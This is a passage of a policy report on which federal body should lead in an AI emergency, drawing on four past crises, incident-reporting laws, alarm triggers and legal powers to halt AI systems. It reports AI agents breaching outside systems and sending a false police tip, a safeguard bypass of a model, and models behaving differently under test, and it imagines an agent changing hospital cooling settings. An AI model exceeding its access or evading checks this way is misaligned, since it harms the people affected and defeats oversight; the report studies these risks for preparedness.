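The health department blamed part of the confusion on HSPD-5 and PPD-44, the presidential directives that still point to different leaders. At a National Security Council meeting during the exercise, participants couldn't tell whether the department or FEMA was leading, or which of them would assign work to their agencies.

The department also had problems that clear leadership would not have solved. It had no way to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. It expected to need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies, but emergency money from Congress can take two months or more to arrive. The country also lacked the factories and raw materials to make enough masks, needles and drugs. The department stood to gain from some of these findings, since it proposed more money and authority for itself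 as the remedy, but the shortages of 2020 confirmed its warning about supplies.

The department's officials have since expressed less concern, telling GAO in December 2024 that no agency had ever refused a request for coordination in an emergency. They had never set up the agreement that would let them take operational control of other departments' medical teams, mainly because they thought the national guidance was sufficient. Their account makes it harder to argue that a lead agency's main problem is other agencies refusing to cooperate, although an agency that agrees to help can still arrive late.

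### COVID-19: five arrangements in nine weeks

The health department finished its report on the exercise in January 2020. The United States recorded its first known COVID-19 case on January 20, so officials had almost no time to fix the problems the exercise had exposed.

Leadership of the federal COVID-19 response changed repeatedly. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) dates the first stage, coordination by the National Security Council, to January 14, 2020. *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the later stages.

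| Start date in 2020 | Who led |
|---|---|
| January 14 | The National Security Council coordinated |
| January 29 | Health Secretary Alex Azar, as head of a White House task force |
| February 26 | Vice President Mike Pence, with Azar still chairing the task force |
| March 13 | The health department, with FEMA coordinating aid under a Stafford Act emergency |
| March 19 | FEMA, with the health department still leading the medical response |

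The plans had assigned leadership in advance, but President Trump then disrupted that arrangement. FEMA took over the lead 50 days after he created the task force.

The government's written plan for COVID-19, issued on March 13, put the health department in charge. FEMA took over six days later, but neither agency revised the plan, which still had health officials deciding where to get medical supplies when FEMA was making those decisions. *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, concluded that the outdated plan had caused confusion and hindered coordination.

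FEMA largely agreed in its review of its own work from January to September 2020, *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021). The existing plans had not allowed for FEMA leading in a pandemic, and FEMA found that this "affected the agency's ability to coordinate an effective response". Neither review estimates how many days were lost or how many people died because of the confusion.

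Most of the inspector general's audit is about failings other than the unclear division of roles between agencies, which only one of its three recommendations addresses. FEMA's system for handling requests accepted duplicates. The auditors examined 4,280 requests for protective equipment and ventilators and found that 384 were duplicates. One FEMA database showed 93.8 million N95 masks supplied by April 19, and another showed 56.8 million. Many new users had no training. FEMA had a written method for allocating ventilators but none for masks and gowns, and its ten regional offices, unsure what headquarters wanted, produced 23 different kinds of report.

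FEMA would probably have had the same faulty database if it had led from January, though an earlier start might have given it time to train people. Representative Xochitl Torres Small argued in July 2020 that the late appointment had put the agency at a disadvantage. California's emergency director also noted FEMA's late takeover but praised its work. However, the takeover may have changed less than it seems. BuzzFeed News obtained emails showing that FEMA's leaders were already deeply involved before March 18 and had wanted the health department to lead.

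Clear leadership didn't fix the supply problems. The inspector general later found that FEMA had not effectively managed the distribution of nearly 886 million medical items between January 2020 and January 2022, according to HSToday. FEMA was the named leader for most of that time.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes more than a decade of persistent problems in how the health department led and coordinated emergency responses, and finds that they affected the response to COVID-19. GAO found the department falling short in five areas, including clear roles, data and communication, so its criticism covers more than who was in charge.

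GAO came closest to linking leadership to a specific harm when it examined medical supplies. In September 2020, it recommended that the health department work with FEMA on a plan to relieve shortages. The department had not done so by January 2022, two years into the pandemic, and GAO concluded that this contributed to the shortages at that time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS falling short in handling public health crises, GAO says*. Because both agencies had already been told what to do, the problem looks more like poor follow-through than unclear leadership.

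Handovers also caused problems. When FEMA took over, it received eight task forces from the health department, which worked in parallel with FEMA's existing teams because the two structures didn't match. In May and June, some of the work went back to the health department so that FEMA could prepare for hurricane season. Lee and colleagues note that GAO found the transfer of supply work unclear. Any rule that changes the lead agency when the largest harm changes would need to make such transfers much smoother.

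The case gives some support to naming a leader in advance, because people worked from a plan that no longer described who did what. But the leader the government had named in advance lacked the money and power to direct the response. A permanent AI body could fail in the same way if it could not assign work, or if the President replaced it in the seventh week of an emergency. The case counts more heavily against White House leadership, because the White House kept changing the arrangement.

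### Colonial Pipeline: a cyberattack that became a fuel shortage

On May 7, 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The company, which shipped nearly half of the East Coast's gasoline and jet fuel, shut its whole pipeline for several days.

Existing rules made several agencies responsible. The FBI and CISA had their usual roles in a cyber incident. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the Department of Transportation shared responsibility for pipelines, while the Department of Energy was responsible for the fuel supply. *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (Brooks, Fixler and Montgomery, 2023) reports that the White House gave the job of coordinating to the Department of Energy, which by most accounts did it well.

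Choosing a lead agency took three days at most. An interagency group worked through the weekend, according to E&E News' *Pipeline hack roils U.S. energy*. On Monday the President's homeland security adviser told reporters that the Department of Energy was leading, according to The Hill's *Biden leading 'whole of government' response to Colonial Pipeline attack*. The message was not entirely consistent. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm told a White House briefing that the White House and her department were leading together, and on Wednesday *Homeland Security Chief Vows Government-wide Response to Colonial Pipeline Cyberattack* (Farivar, 2021) described the Department of Homeland Security as the leader.

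This muddle seems to have done little harm, because each agency could see which of its own powers would help and didn't need the Department of Energy to direct it. The White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort* (2021) lists nine federal bodies in the group. The Environmental Protection Agency relaxed fuel standards in three states and Washington, DC. The Department of Transportation let fuel drivers work longer hours. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission prepared to order the pipeline to serve the worst shortages first, if a shipper asked. The Secretary of Homeland Security later let one company move fuel between US ports without meeting the usual requirement to use American ships, according to the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on Restart of Colonial Pipeline* (2021).

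The clearest failure was in sharing information. Colonial told the FBI about the attack, but the FBI didn't tell CISA for several hours, and neither Colonial nor the FBI immediately told TSA or the Department of Transportation. CISA's acting director later testified that he didn't think Colonial would have contacted his agency. Naming a leader earlier might not have helped, because PPD-41 already clearly required the first agency that learned of an incident, in this case the FBI, to notify the others rapidly.

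Brooks and colleagues also found that CISA and TSA played only a minor part in the response. At a House hearing, members of Congress asked why Energy had led when Homeland Security had more of the relevant authority, but nobody from Energy was there to answer. Their concern has some merit, because a department focused on fuel may pay too little attention to how the attackers got in.

Other obstacles had little to do with who was leading. No rule required Colonial to report the attack. The company had already declined several of TSA's offers to assess its security. After the attack, it hired a private firm and turned down CISA's technical help. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on May 12. A different federal leader could hardly have gotten it running much sooner.

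Of the four cases, Colonial Pipeline best supports White House leadership. The White House quickly put in charge the department that dealt with the most pressing harm. The case also shows the risk of fixing the lead by sector in advance, because the agencies assigned to pipelines were poorly placed to manage a petrol shortage. But the emergency was short, and everyone knew from the ransom note on the first day what kind of event it was.

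### Change Healthcare: no overall leader

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes insurance claims and payments between insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. On February 21, 2024, the company discovered a ransomware attack and disconnected the affected systems. Pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance, some patients went without prescriptions or had operations postponed, and hospitals stopped receiving much of their income.

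Ihme, Boling and colleagues (2025), in *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?*, put hospitals' losses in early March at about $100 million a day. By the end of the month, insurers' delayed payments had reached an estimated $6.3 billion. Prescription systems mostly returned within a month, but the company's services were only "near normal" in June.

Nobody led the whole federal response, and officials never settled who should. The health department dealt with hospitals and payments and coordinated with the FBI and CISA, which kept their usual cyber roles. The government never classed the attack as a significant cyber incident, so it didn't form a unified coordination group.

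Ihme and colleagues consider this a serious failure and want one fixed lead agency for all cyber incidents. Their account suggests that the lack of information was a harder problem. UnitedHealth shared little about the attack, and congressional researchers thought in April that CISA probably didn't know enough to call it significant. A fixed lead agency would have lacked the same information unless it could require the company to share it. The article also contains small errors, such as calling the American Hospital Association the "American Health Association", so it is weaker evidence than the official audits of the COVID-19 response.

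The evidence of delay is better for financial relief. The health department's Medicare and Medicaid agency had opened applications by mid-March, about three weeks after the outage began. On March 19 nearly 100 members of Congress urged the department to use its full authority to get hospitals and doctors paid. If a more forceful leader had brought relief forward by a week, it could have covered up to $700 million of missing income (7 days × $100 million a day). That is a generous upper limit, and the members of Congress were complaining about an agency that was already responsible for relief.

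The damage was so widespread mainly because hospitals and pharmacies across the country relied on one company and had no quick substitute. A permanent body might have identified that dependence beforehand and arranged a backup, or at least known whom to call at UnitedHealth. The case therefore supports having such a body plan for emergencies more than it supports putting it in charge of them. It also shows a weakness in the existing plans, which did not produce an overall leader even after weeks of disrupted medical care.

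### CrowdStrike: no attacker to pursue

The CrowdStrike outage is the closest of the four cases to an AI malfunction. Shortly after midnight Eastern time on July 19, 2024, the security company sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update referred to a 21st piece of data when the software supplied only 20. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some emergency call centres lost service. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they examined, though CrowdStrike disputed their method.

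During the CrowdStrike outage, the White House gathered reports from departments, while CISA published advice and warned about criminals posing as helpers. The government does not appear to have named an overall leader or classed the outage as a significant cyber incident, and there is little sign that this slowed the recovery. CrowdStrike identified the cause within hours, announced that it was not an attack and published repair instructions. Customers most needed technicians, and a federal leader would have had few to send.

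There was no attacker for the FBI to pursue, so the threat response part of the federal cyber plan barely applied. This made recovery simpler, because hospitals could restart their computers without waiting for investigators to copy evidence.

But no independent body had a clear duty to find out what had gone wrong. CrowdStrike investigated itself and published its findings in August. Members of Congress questioned one of its executives in September. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel created after the Colonial attack to study major cyber incidents, does not appear to have reviewed the outage. After an AI malfunction, the developer might likewise be the only one to investigate, even though it would have good reason to play down its mistakes.

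Thousands of organisations recovered from the CrowdStrike outage without a national leader, which supports defenders of the existing plans. But they recovered quickly because CrowdStrike recognised its mistake and told everyone. In the 40-hospital scenario, nobody finds the cause until about hour 24, so no one could send hospitals repair instructions on the first morning.

### How much four cases can prove

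| Event | Overall federal leader | Harm that reviewers linked to leadership | Other main causes | Position it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Health department in the plans; FEMA after 50 days | Confused roles and weaker coordination | Scarce supplies, poor data, too little training | A permanent body, if it has money and power and the President keeps it |
| Colonial Pipeline | Energy, within three days | CISA and TSA on the margins | Slow sharing of information, no duty to report | The White House |
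| Change Healthcare | None | A disjointed response, according to Ihme and colleagues | Dependence on one company, which shared little | A permanent body, for planning |
| CrowdStrike | None | No official finding of harm | Repairs by hand | Existing plans |

These four emergencies differ in almost everything, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of leadership. In the first two rows, COVID-19 took the longest to settle who would lead and did by far the most damage, while officials settled who would lead on Colonial Pipeline in three days and the fuel was moving again within a week. But a brief fuel shortage is easier than a pandemic both to assign to a department and to end. To isolate the effect of leadership, researchers would need similar emergencies that differed only in who led.

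The SolarWinds espionage campaign is a partial comparison. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in widely used software. The government classed the attack as significant on December 16, 2020, three days after CISA ordered civilian agencies to act. It formed a unified coordination group but didn't name an overall leader until mid-February, when it chose Anne Neuberger of the National Security Council staff. A month after the group disbanded in April, most agencies still hadn't filed the reports required by law. Ihme and colleagues criticise this response as well as the two cyber responses that had no such group, so formal arrangements aren't clearly linked to better responses.

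Reviewers also tend to study what went wrong. The National Academies note that after-action reviews follow no standard method and that worries about liability and politics can make them less frank. Unclear roles are a fairly comfortable finding, because an agency can respond by promising a new document without admitting to a bad decision.

Nobody appears to have counted how often leadership is unclear in emergencies that go well. If it is unclear in eight out of ten of them, finding unclear leadership in a handful of bad emergencies would be almost no evidence that it made them worse. The same finding would be quite strong evidence if leadership is unclear in only one out of ten emergencies that go well.

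The reviews show that in both the 2019 exercise and the pandemic, people didn't know whom to ask or where to send information. The National Academies suggest that clear roles set in advance "may help alleviate some of the confusion", which seems about as strong a conclusion as the evidence allows. That is enough to justify inexpensive steps, such as a list of default leaders and a one-page handover note, but it doesn't show that a large new office would have saved many lives.

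In March 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, argued that relationships, rather than official designations, should guide which agency takes the lead with a critical infrastructure sector, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*. He was talking about routine work with companies as well as emergencies. The Colonial Pipeline response partly supports his view, because agencies that were willing to cooperate did useful work even though some people were wrong about which agency was leading. But relationships helped CISA very little when Colonial hired a private firm instead, and they are hard to build with an AI developer when nobody knows its product is involved.

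An AI emergency could also leave much less time to choose a leader than these cases did. In the 40-hospital scenario, power is back by hour 72, so a 50-day search for the right leader would be useless. Even the three days that the White House may have needed in 2021 would end only as power returned. The officials who chose Energy also had a ransom note and a closed pipeline to guide them, whereas at hour 6 of the scenario nobody yet knows that the failures are connected.

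## Would officials recognise an AI emergency in time?

A leader named in advance can't act until somebody realises that the plan applies. In the 40-hospital scenario, the software company doesn't find the AI agent's changes until about hour 24. Before then, anyone raising the alarm would have to rely on a symptom, such as a warm operating theatre, or on a suspicion inside the company that made the agent.

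### Where a warning could stall

Suppose an engineer at the agent's developer notices at hour 5 that the agent replaced an unusual number of settings overnight. The records show a successful job, so the engineer first has to persuade a manager that something may be wrong. The manager will probably ask the company's lawyers, who may want the investigation finished before anyone calls the government.

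OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of the company's agents had breached the Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The engineer could go straight to officials. California protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who looks after cooling software may not qualify. CISA has a public hotline, but the engineer may not think to call a cybersecurity agency when there has been no hack.

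A warning from a hospital would take more steps to reach federal officials. The hospital's engineers would tell its managers, who might tell the state health department, which might tell the federal one. One hot operating theatre is not a federal matter, so people at each step would have a good reason to wait. Only someone near the end of this chain could see that eleven hospitals have the same problem. Federal privacy rules require hospitals to report breaches of patient data, but not a cooling failure that exposes none.

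Utilities have the fastest route for reporting an emergency. They must alert the Department of Energy within an hour of some major grid failures, and within six hours if 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or more. In the scenario, the department would hear about a large blackout quickly, but the utility would probably attribute it to the storm in its first report. Utilities may also have to file several reports. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a panel at which GAO heard that one cyber incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

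Someone then has to compare the reports and recognise that they are connected. CISA introduced a new incident form on November 9 and expects the better data to help it link activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). But the form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat, and an AI agent's accidental error doesn't fit any of these well.

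The Super Intelligence Force put the Pentagon's Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for reports from AI developers, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Unless that process includes CISA, which isn't a member of the Force, developers' reports could go to one set of officials and hospitals' reports to another.

### Who has to report what

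No federal law clearly requires an AI company to report that its agent has broken into someone else's system. The main reporting duties come from states, the European Union, and a federal cyber law that is not yet fully in effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What they must report | Status in early December 2026 |
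|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable public authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | "Critical safety incidents" | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Essentially the same as California | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Essentially the same as California | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
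| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | "Serious incidents" | In force |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations, to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Qualifying cyber incidents and ransom payments | Waiting for a final rule |

California's definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with model weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California officials said that OpenAI's hacking of Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving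 Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta found no breakout that had clearly met the threshold.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The European Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

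CIRCIA would reach far more organisations. A security executive quoted in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) estimated that about 316,000 would have to comply, including hospitals. CISA could subpoena those that didn't, and the government could take them to court. Congress passed the law in March 2022, but the reporting duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026. It sent the rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, where it was still under review on November 10. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

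The White House has also pressured AI companies directly. In October the Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that wants the administration's goodwill would probably comply, but the demand isn't a statute that defines an incident and sets a penalty.

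The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in the same month are broader than the state laws and include near-misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. But they exclude actions that an outside attacker directed. At hour 24 of the scenario, nobody knows whether an attacker took over the agent, so the developer couldn't be sure which kind of incident it was reporting.

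### Why a report doesn't start a response

Most of these deadlines are too slow for a three-day emergency. If the developer learned of the agent's changes at hour 24, a 24-hour deadline would expire at hour 48 and a 72-hour deadline at hour 96, at least a day after power returned. California's ordinary 15-day deadline would expire more than two weeks after the first operating theatre overheated.

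The deadlines also start only when a company discovers or identifies an incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip. According to Hoefer, Anthropic discovered this in late September and called the police in early October. Nearly all of the delay came before discovery, so a stricter deadline would have saved a few days at most. Anthropic's models also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, some in May and some in August, and the public learned of them in October.

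Even a prompt report might not reach anyone who could use it. California's emergency services office is allowed to pass a report to the federal government, but the law doesn't require it to. An EU report goes to Brussels. Neither recipient can declare a Stafford Act emergency or form a unified coordination group in Washington, and no federal plan sets out what the official who receives the news should do next. The FBI took several hours to tell CISA about the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, even though it had a clear duty to do so.

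These laws seem better suited to learning from incidents than to managing them. To improve that learning, GovAI proposes requiring reports of near-misses, including those during training and internal use, and independent investigations of the serious ones. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its owner. Tracing would help during an emergency too, because a utility that finds an unfamiliar agent on its network needs to know whom to call.

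### The Force's advice on liability

Companies delay reporting partly because they fear punishment. The Super Intelligence Force discussed only possible approaches to this problem on November 12, not a new legal protection, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which draws on a CSIS newsletter, the Force then advised federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report cyber vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The Force also wanted less duplication in reporting rules and more protection for infrastructure operators from punitive regulatory action. CSIS describes the advice as help for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) presents it as leniency for AI companies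 whose models carry out attacks, a policy that would be much harder to defend.

On December 7, the administration told regulators to review their policies immediately and encourage "voluntary and proactive information sharing", according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Agencies have 12 months to prepare their measures, and companies remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat, according to *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites Bloomberg. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which already protects companies from liability for some kinds of sharing, was due to lapse on December 11.

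The policy could help with the software company in the scenario, which might hesitate to admit that it let an agent change every site at once. But the Force's advice concerned regulators, so the company would still have to worry about lawsuits from hospitals and patients. Leniency would do less to get the hospitals to come forward, because they don't know that their repair problem is worth reporting.

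### What exercises have found

The RAND exercise about a huge cyberattack is part of a series called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence). Each exercise is a two-hour simulation of a cabinet-level meeting, designed for ten to 16 people and requiring no preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Participants hear a briefing and discuss options for the President, then repeat both steps after the crisis changes. RAND's analysts compare the notes from different runs to identify the questions, capabilities and plans that came up.

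The cyberattack scenario had 50 participants across its four runs, of whom 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. Participants disagreed about how to treat China, and Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and a response plan written before the crisis. They didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they relied on the government's list of critical infrastructure sectors.

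The most useful finding here is probably that the participants needed outside help. They recognised that most AI experts work for private companies and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. In the scenario, the President's advisers would have to wait for a building-software company to read its logs.

But the exercise can't show whether officials would recognise an AI emergency in time, because it begins after they have recognised a crisis. RAND's script provides the deaths, the meeting and, a week later, the cause, so participants don't have to work out that problems in eleven hot operating theatres are connected or decide whether to wake a cabinet member. RAND invited current officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Its list doesn't mention the health, energy or homeland security departments,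 where many of the first warnings would arrive.

CISA's exercises were closer to the working level. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two that the agency held in 2024 with companies, other federal agencies and international partners. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their response without touching real systems. CISA wanted to see how companies would handle a multi-stage AI incident, what information they could share, and where their plans and the government's fell short. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook.

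CISA's playbook, published in January 2025, explains what companies should tell the agency about an AI-related cyber incident and what it will do with the information, but sharing is voluntary. CISA has published less than RAND about how participants behaved, so it is hard to judge how much the exercises improved the playbook. Inviting operators to the exercises was a good choice, because a hospital or utility is more likely than a cabinet secretary to see the first signs of an emergency.

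Simulations are useful for exposing missing plans and mistaken assumptions. The health department's 2019 pandemic exercise revealed confusion about who was in charge, months before the same confusion arose during COVID-19. But simulations are a poor way to estimate how likely an emergency is or how long people would take to notice one, because participants arrive expecting trouble. A better test of recognition would be to send a few ambiguous reports to real duty officers during an ordinary week and measure how long they take to connect the reports.

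### RAND's proposals for loss of control

Another RAND study, by Somani and colleagues, found no consensus in 2025 on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs would be best. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checks. A model might also behave differently in a test than in use, and people can run and modify openly released models without anyone monitoring them.

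To improve detection, the study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that researchers develop standard tests and that governments share more information and track computing resources. Tracking might reveal an escaped model running on many chips, but it would be little help in detecting the agent in the scenario, which runs where it is supposed to.

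The escalation proposals are more relevant to a maintenance agent. Developers would write clear procedures for escalating warnings and practise them regularly. Governments would consider mandatory reporting, set up channels for developers' employees to raise concerns, and protect whistleblowers. The engineer who noticed something at hour 5 would then have a number to call and less reason to be afraid of using it.

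The study also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response. This is the most important gap, because even if better channels deliver a warning, the official who receives it may have no rule for acting on it.

### Choosing a trigger

A trigger agreed in advance would give officials a rule for recognising an emergency. It can depend on what an AI system can do, what it is observed doing, or how much harm has occurred. A trigger based on capability can fire before anything goes wrong, but a dangerous ability may never lead to an emergency. Officials can use a trigger based on harm without knowing the cause, but people are already suffering when it fires.

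The right sensitivity depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the extra harm from responding late to a real emergency, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that responding late would cost an extra $20 million. As a first step, a conference call costing $20,000 in staff time is worth making if the chance of a real emergency is above about 0.1 percent. Disconnecting the building software, which might cause $5 million of disruption, is worth doing only if the chance is above 20 percent (5 ÷ 25).

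Real emergencies are rare, so even a good trigger will mostly produce false alarms. Suppose that two of 1,000 clusters of hospital equipment failures in a year are the start of a cascade. A trigger that catches both and wrongly fires on 2 percent of the other 998 would produce about 22 alarms, of which only 9 percent would be real. An alarm would therefore justify a call, but not disconnecting anything.

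These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out the fact that people stop responding after too many false alarms. Still, it supports a trigger that is easy to set off and starts with a step that causes little disruption, such as requiring the agencies and companies to compare what they know. Officials would then need stronger evidence for each more disruptive step.

Here is how one trigger of each kind would work in the 40-hospital scenario:

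| Basis | Example of a trigger | When it would fire | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model passes a set threshold in tests of its hacking ability | Months before, or never | Gives no sign that anything is wrong on the night |
| Observed behaviour | An agent changes the same safety setting at more than ten sites within an hour without human approval | Soon after 2 a.m. | Ordinary bulk updates look the same |
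| Harm | Three or more hospitals in different cities lose cooling within six hours for no known reason | By hour 6, if the hospitals report it | Depends on reports that hospitals don't have to make |

The NSA already designates models with strong cyber abilities, which is somewhat like a capability trigger, but it might never designate the model behind a maintenance agent.

The behaviour trigger is the fastest by several hours, but only the software company or the developer could see it fire. It would make more sense for the trigger to pause the agent and page an engineer, who could check one hospital before the agent continued, than to alert Washington after every bulk update. That would probably have ended this emergency by early morning, but it depends on the company installing the trigger.

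Federal officials would have more control over a harm trigger. It would need a simple rule requiring hospitals to report an unexplained loss of cooling, perhaps to the state health department, and requiring the state to forward reports within an hour or so. A July heatwave would cause some false alarms. But with eleven hospitals affected by hour 6, health officials could be on a call with the software company 18 hours before the company found the changes by itself. Its engineers would then know to look for whatever had changed at all eleven hospitals overnight.

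## Can anyone in government order an AI system stopped?

Suppose health officials did reach the software company at hour 6, and its engineers traced the bad settings to the AI agent. Somebody would still have to stop the agent. The software company could withdraw its login, the developer could suspend the agent for every customer, or the cloud provider could shut down the servers that run it. No federal department has a power designed to make them act if all three hesitate. The energy secretary can give orders to utilities and CISA can give orders to civilian agencies, but neither can give orders to an AI developer.

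The government's lack of legal power to order containment is a bigger problem than its lack of a leader. Leading the response gives an agency no new legal authority, and even the President generally needs a law that allows him to give orders to a private company. A few existing laws might work, but Congress wrote them for wars, sanctions, trade or fraud, so they cover only some AI emergencies.

### Laws written for other purposes

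The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so the President wouldn't have to declare an emergency first. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can require a company to refrain from certain actions. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the President may allocate a developer's computers away from a dangerous AI agent.

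A judge might well be sceptical, because the act is mainly for obtaining goods and services that the country needs, and this emergency involves no shortage of the agent. The act would be more useful for consequence management, since officials could use it to move hospitals to the front of a manufacturer's queue for generators. Congress renews most of the act for limited periods, so officials would need to check that it was still in force.

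The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block transactions and prohibit the use of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but the act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The act could help cut off a foreign group that had hijacked the agent in the 40-hospital scenario, but it would be poorly suited to an American company's mistake at American hospitals.

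Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the most drastic of these laws. In a national emergency, the President can close radio stations or take control of them. The President can close wire communication facilities, which probably include the cables and switches that carry internet traffic, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. A data centre that runs an AI model may not count as a communications facility. Closing the network around it instead would also disconnect hospitals that use the same network.

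A court can order a developer to stop if someone has a legal claim against it. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the danger is immediate. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. A precedent for stopping software dates from 2011, when a federal court in Connecticut let officials take over the servers behind Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send those computers a command to stop the malicious program.

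The Justice Department relied on laws against fraud and illegal interception in that case, and an agent that misjudges cooling settings commits neither. The hospitals could sue the developer themselves, but their lawyers would need evidence that the agent was responsible.

### How the Commerce Department stopped a model in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict an AI model, although they had looked no more promising than the other options. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either version.

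The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect "a global kill switch".

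The government was reacting to a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known, and objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

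The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence because foreign military intelligence might use its product. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent similar private letters fairly regularly about semiconductor sales to China, but finds the breadth of this one unprecedented.

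These provisions probably do not cover a model that people use over the internet. An export normally means that a product or technology crosses a border or goes to a foreign recipient, whereas a user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that members thought the existing rules did not cover it.

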